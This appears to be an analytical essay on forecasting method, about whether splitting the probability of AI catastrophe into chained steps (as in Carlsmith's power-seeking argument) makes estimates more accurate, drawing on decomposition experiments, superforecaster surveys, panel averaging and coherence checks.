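In an estimate that multiplies six steps, lowering each step from 80% to 70% cuts the total by more than half. In one that combines eight independent routes to catastrophe, raising each route from 1% to 2% nearly doubles the total. Few people could justify choosing 80% over 70% for a step that has no precedent. Avoiding extreme answers causes the largest errors. If the true probability of each of the six steps is 95%, the total is 74%, but someone who never goes above 80% will get 26%. If the true probability of each of the eight routes is 0.1%, the total is 0.8%, but someone who never goes below 1% will get 7.7%.

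A chain may therefore correct one bias and introduce another. Multiplying the steps will usually lower the estimate of a reader who found a smooth story too convincing, as people do when they make conjunction errors. If the reader then lists every other route to catastrophe, the estimate may rise again, partly because people tend to give separate parts more weight than the whole, as support theory describes. The two changes might cancel out, but only by chance.

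Decomposition also doesn't prevent the explanation effect, because answering a conditional question requires imagining that the condition is true. To estimate the probability of Carlsmith's fifth premise, a reader has to suppose that powerful AI systems exist, seek power and have already done a trillion dollars of damage. On Koehler's account, supposing something is true makes the evidence seem to fit it. The reader may then overestimate how likely the next step is, which is the opposite of the mistake that worries Yudkowsky.

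These errors can compound. Suppose the correct probability for each of six steps is 70%, and imagining the story multiplies the estimated odds of each step by 1.5. The estimate for each step rises to about 78%, and the product of all six rises from 12% to 22%. Researchers could measure the net effect by asking people conditional questions about events that have since been resolved, but there seems to be no such study for AI.

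### Tests with quantities

Most of the evidence that decomposition improves accuracy comes from estimates of quantities. In *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) randomly assigned 280 people to estimate quantities either directly or by estimating components that they could multiply together. The table gives the average factor by which people's answers were too high or too low for six of the ten problems.

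| Quantity | Correct answer | Direct estimate wrong by a factor of | Decomposed estimate wrong by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| US car accidents per year | 24.1 million | 93 | 1.9 |
| Area of the US in square miles | 3.5 million | 34 | 1.7 |
| Bushels of wheat grown worldwide per year | 4.2 billion | 46 | 6.9 |
| Circulation of the magazine *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.8 | 11 |
| US presidents | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
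| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 47 |

Decomposition improved estimates for five of the six large numbers and worsened them for three of the four small ones. MacGregor and Armstrong describe the gain for large numbers as roughly 20-fold, but 20 is the median amount by which the error factor fell. The median error factor fell from about 27 to about 8, which is closer to a threefold improvement. For the small numbers, the median error factor rose from about 3 to about 10.

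A reanalysis of earlier experiments showed a similar pattern. For six large quantities about which people disagreed widely, decomposition reduced the typical error from a factor of 99 to a factor of 3. For five smaller quantities about which people mostly agreed, it increased the typical error from a factor of 1.8 to a factor of 2.3.

MacGregor and Armstrong say that decomposition works only when the target is hard to estimate, the parts are easier to estimate, and the errors in the parts don't all go in the same direction. The immigration problem did not meet the second condition, because people disagreed about each part as much as about the answer.

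An estimate of AI catastrophe clearly meets the first condition. The second may hold for the step about whether companies will have incentives to build powerful systems, since there is evidence about what companies want. It probably doesn't hold for the step about whether a trillion dollars of damage would lead to the loss of human control, which seems as hard to judge as the original question.

The condition about errors is the most worrying for people who have read the same scenarios. If six components are each 20% too high, their product is almost three times what it should be. The review *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation* warns that multiplied estimates are especially sensitive to correlated errors. A general feeling that AI is dangerous, or that such fears are silly, could push the estimate for every step in the same direction.

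It is unclear whether decomposition's success with very large numbers extends to very small ones. MacGregor and Armstrong expected people to guess too high for values such as one in ten million, which would give decomposition the same advantage, but none of their ten problems tested this. Even when decomposition brings an estimate closer to the truth, the range around it can be too narrow, so Henrion, Fischer and Mullin (1993) studied both the accuracy and the calibration of people's probability distributions in *Divide and Conquer?*.

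### Tests with probabilities

Researchers have done much less testing of decomposition on probabilities. *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* describes two experiments in which graduate business students judged 32 general knowledge questions, both directly and with the help of a related event. The decomposed answers were more accurate, and they changed less when the students took the questionnaire again.

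This is encouraging, but the method isn't the same as multiplying a chain. For a target A and a related event B, it uses the rule:

P(A) = P(A given B) × P(B) + P(A given not B) × P(not B)

The second half covers the cases in which B doesn't happen, which a chain leaves out. Carlsmith's figures give a 21% chance that his first three premises are true, and a 25% chance of catastrophe if they are. Suppose he had also estimated a 1% chance of catastrophe if at least one of them is false. The total would be 0.21 × 25% + 0.79 × 1%, or about 6%. He reached a similar figure by adding a point or two at the end, but a separate 1% estimate would let readers see where the extra risk came from and dispute it.

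Breaking a question into parts has worked less well for forecasts than for general-knowledge questions. When untrained forecasters judged the parts of combined events separately and researchers calculated the overall probabilities from those judgments, the results were no better calibrated than when the forecasters judged each whole event at once.

*There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, found almost no tests of forecasting yes-or-no events by multiplying probabilities. It relies on a 2006 research review by Lawrence and colleagues, who found few studies that compared decomposed forecasts with a control group. Most of those studies decomposed business data, for example by separating a trend from seasonal changes. Lawrence and colleagues also noted that decomposition can reduce accuracy if the parts are less familiar than the whole, or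 if answering many questions tires people.

The post suggests an experiment in which four forecasters spend 20 minutes on each question, choosing at random whether to break it into steps. Together they could make 70 forecasts in under six hours. So few forecasts would reveal only a large difference between the two methods, but a forecasting platform could run the same experiment on thousands of questions. Until someone does, we don't know whether multiplying the probabilities of the steps makes forecasts of unusual events better or worse.

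### What superforecasters did with the same premises

In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment asked superforecasters to judge Carlsmith's premises. Carlsmith's post *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* reports the medians:

| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful systems are possible and affordable | 65% | 80% |
| Strong incentives | 80% | 90% |
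| Safe systems are much harder to build | 40% | 58% |
| Over $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 25% |
| Permanent disempowerment | 40% | 5% |
| Existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |

The superforecasters gave higher probabilities than Carlsmith to the first three premises and much lower probabilities to the rest. The product of their medians is 0.2%, about a twenty-fifth of his. They differed most from him on whether AI systems that had done a trillion dollars of damage would go on to take permanent control. They also differed greatly on the last premise, though Carlsmith says it is substantially an ethical question about the value of a future without human control. Replacing their 40% for that premise with his 95% would raise their product to 0.5%.

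The best argument for decomposition in this field is that it helps people find where they disagree, which is useful even if the total is inaccurate. Two people whose overall estimates are 5% and 0.2% have little to discuss until they compare steps. If one gives a particular step 40% and the other gives it 5%, they can ask what governments would do after the damage, whether anyone could switch the systems off, and what evidence would change their minds.

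When asked for the probability that all six premises were true, however, the superforecasters gave a median of 1%, five times the product of their medians for the separate premises. The multiple stage fallacy could explain this, if those separate answers were too moderate or too loosely connected. The survey raised this problem with them and asked whether their multiplied answer differed from the one they would have given without the steps. The gap could also arise because multiplying the group's medians need not give the median of the forecasters' individual products.

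### Averaging and uncertain steps

Suppose two forecasters estimate the probability of a chain of two steps. One gives both steps 90%, for an overall probability of 81%. The other gives both steps 10%, for an overall probability of 1%. The average of their overall probabilities is 41%. An analyst who first averages their answers to each step gets 50% and 50%, for an overall probability of 25%. If instead one forecaster says 90% and 10% and the other says 10% and 90%, both have an overall probability of 9%, but averaging the steps first still gives 25%. The results differ in both cases even though neither forecaster has made a mistake.

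A panel should multiply each person's probabilities for the steps before combining them across people, and publish each person's result. Averaging each step across the panel first may produce an estimate that nobody on the panel holds, and it can be too high or too low depending on whether people who are pessimistic about one step are also pessimistic about the others.

One person can also be unsure about each step. An expert might think that the right figure for each of six steps is equally likely to be 10% or 90%, independently of the other steps. Her average for each step is 50%, so her overall probability is 1.6%. But the median is 0.07%, and the overall probability is below 1% in 57 of the 64 possible combinations and 53% in one.

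Both figures describe the same beliefs. For deciding how much harm to expect, she should use 1.6%, because it includes the small chance that every step is likely. The median describes the typical case well, but it would lead her to ignore that combination, which matters most. The spread also shows that it would be very useful to find out which combination is real. If she reported only a single number for the chain, readers would see neither the spread nor the difference between the two figures.

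Carlsmith tried low and high figures for his premises and got totals from about 1% to 40%. Sampling at random from a range for each premise narrowed the result somewhat, but he notes that this misses some of the correlations between errors. Jackson and colleagues make the same criticism of current risk models, most of which assume that their inputs are independent. In their example, an AI model that is good at creating malware is probably also good at helping it avoid detection. Modelling such links is hard because the number of pairs grows quickly, from ten with five inputs to 45 with ten.

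Random errors matter as well as shared ones. *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition* derives a formula for how errors in the parts carry over into the combined estimate, which lets an analyst compare that estimate with a direct one. Whether decomposition reduces random error depends on how reliably people can judge the parts. If someone can answer the original question fairly consistently but not the questions it is split into, decomposition will make the answer less stable.

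### Checking whether the numbers agree

In a coherence check, the analyst asks for more numbers than necessary and looks for contradictions. Kaufman gives the example of someone who says there is a 50% chance of going to war, a 50% chance of war with Russia and a 50% chance of war with China. These answers are consistent only if the country would fight both or neither.

The contradiction between Carlsmith's two versions is much smaller. The three-premise version drops the requirement for strong incentives, so it describes a broader event and can't be less probable than the six-premise version. But its premises multiply to 4.6%, while those of the six-premise version multiply to 5.1%. He rounds both to 5% and warns that small differences mean nothing, which is reasonable here, though the check would be more useful if the gap were larger.

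For a panel, the simplest check is to ask for the event, its complement (the event not happening) and its parts. Suppose an expert answers three questions about this century on separate pages:

- Loss of control over AI causes a catastrophe: 6%.
- AI causes a catastrophe in some other way: 4%.
- AI causes no catastrophe: 94%.

If the expert takes the first two to be mutually exclusive, the answers should add up to 100%, but they add up to 104%. The analyst can remove the excess in several ways:

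| Adjustment | Loss of control | Other AI catastrophe | No catastrophe | Total catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 4% | 94% | 10% or 6% |
| Divide every answer by 1.04 | 5.8% | 3.8% | 90.4% | 9.6% |
| Subtract the same amount from every answer | 4.7% | 2.7% | 92.7% | 7.3% |

Subtracting the same amount from each answer gives the coherent set of numbers with the smallest total squared change from the originals. Dividing keeps the ratios between the answers, so it takes most of the excess from the largest one. Both results obey the rules of probability, but they differ by more than two percentage points, which could change whether a risk exceeds a policy limit. Equal subtraction can also make small probabilities negative. A route estimated at 1% would fall below zero, and the analyst would then have to set it to zero and readjust the rest.

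The rules don't determine which adjustment is right. The total should be 6% if naming the two kinds of catastrophe inflated the expert's estimates of them, and 10% if the expert forgot the second kind when thinking about a safe century. It is therefore better to ask experts to resolve the contradiction before applying a formula.

Automatic adjustment has worked well on questions with correct answers. Karvetski, Olson, Mandel and Twardy (2013) asked people for extra, related probabilities, made each person's answers coherent, and gave more weight to people whose initial answers were more coherent. This improved accuracy by up to 30% over a simple average. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami adjusted the probabilities given by the 50 intelligence analysts in their trial of competing hypotheses, half of whom had trained in that method. Making each analyst's probabilities add up correctly and then averaging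 across analysts reduced the mean error by 61%.

Part of that 61% came from averaging, which often improves estimates even without coherence correction. The analysts' problem also supplied the figures needed to calculate the answer, so much of their error came from mishandling those figures. An expert on AI catastrophe has no such figures and is uncertain mainly about the inputs. Coherence correction should still catch errors where the probabilities of the parts add up to more than the probability of the whole, and it requires only a few extra questions.

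Checking that the parts agree can't catch an error that affects all the numbers consistently. Suppose an expert would have given loss of control 3%, other AI catastrophes 2% and no catastrophe 95%, but after years of reading scenarios gives 12%, 8% and 80%. Both sets add up to 100% and would pass every check described here. Dawid, in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, proved that a forecaster whose probabilities are coherent, and who updates them by the rules, must expect to be well calibrated, meaning that events will happen about as often as she predicts. The theorem applies whether the expert's total for catastrophe is 5% or 20%, so she would expect this even if her estimates were all inflated.
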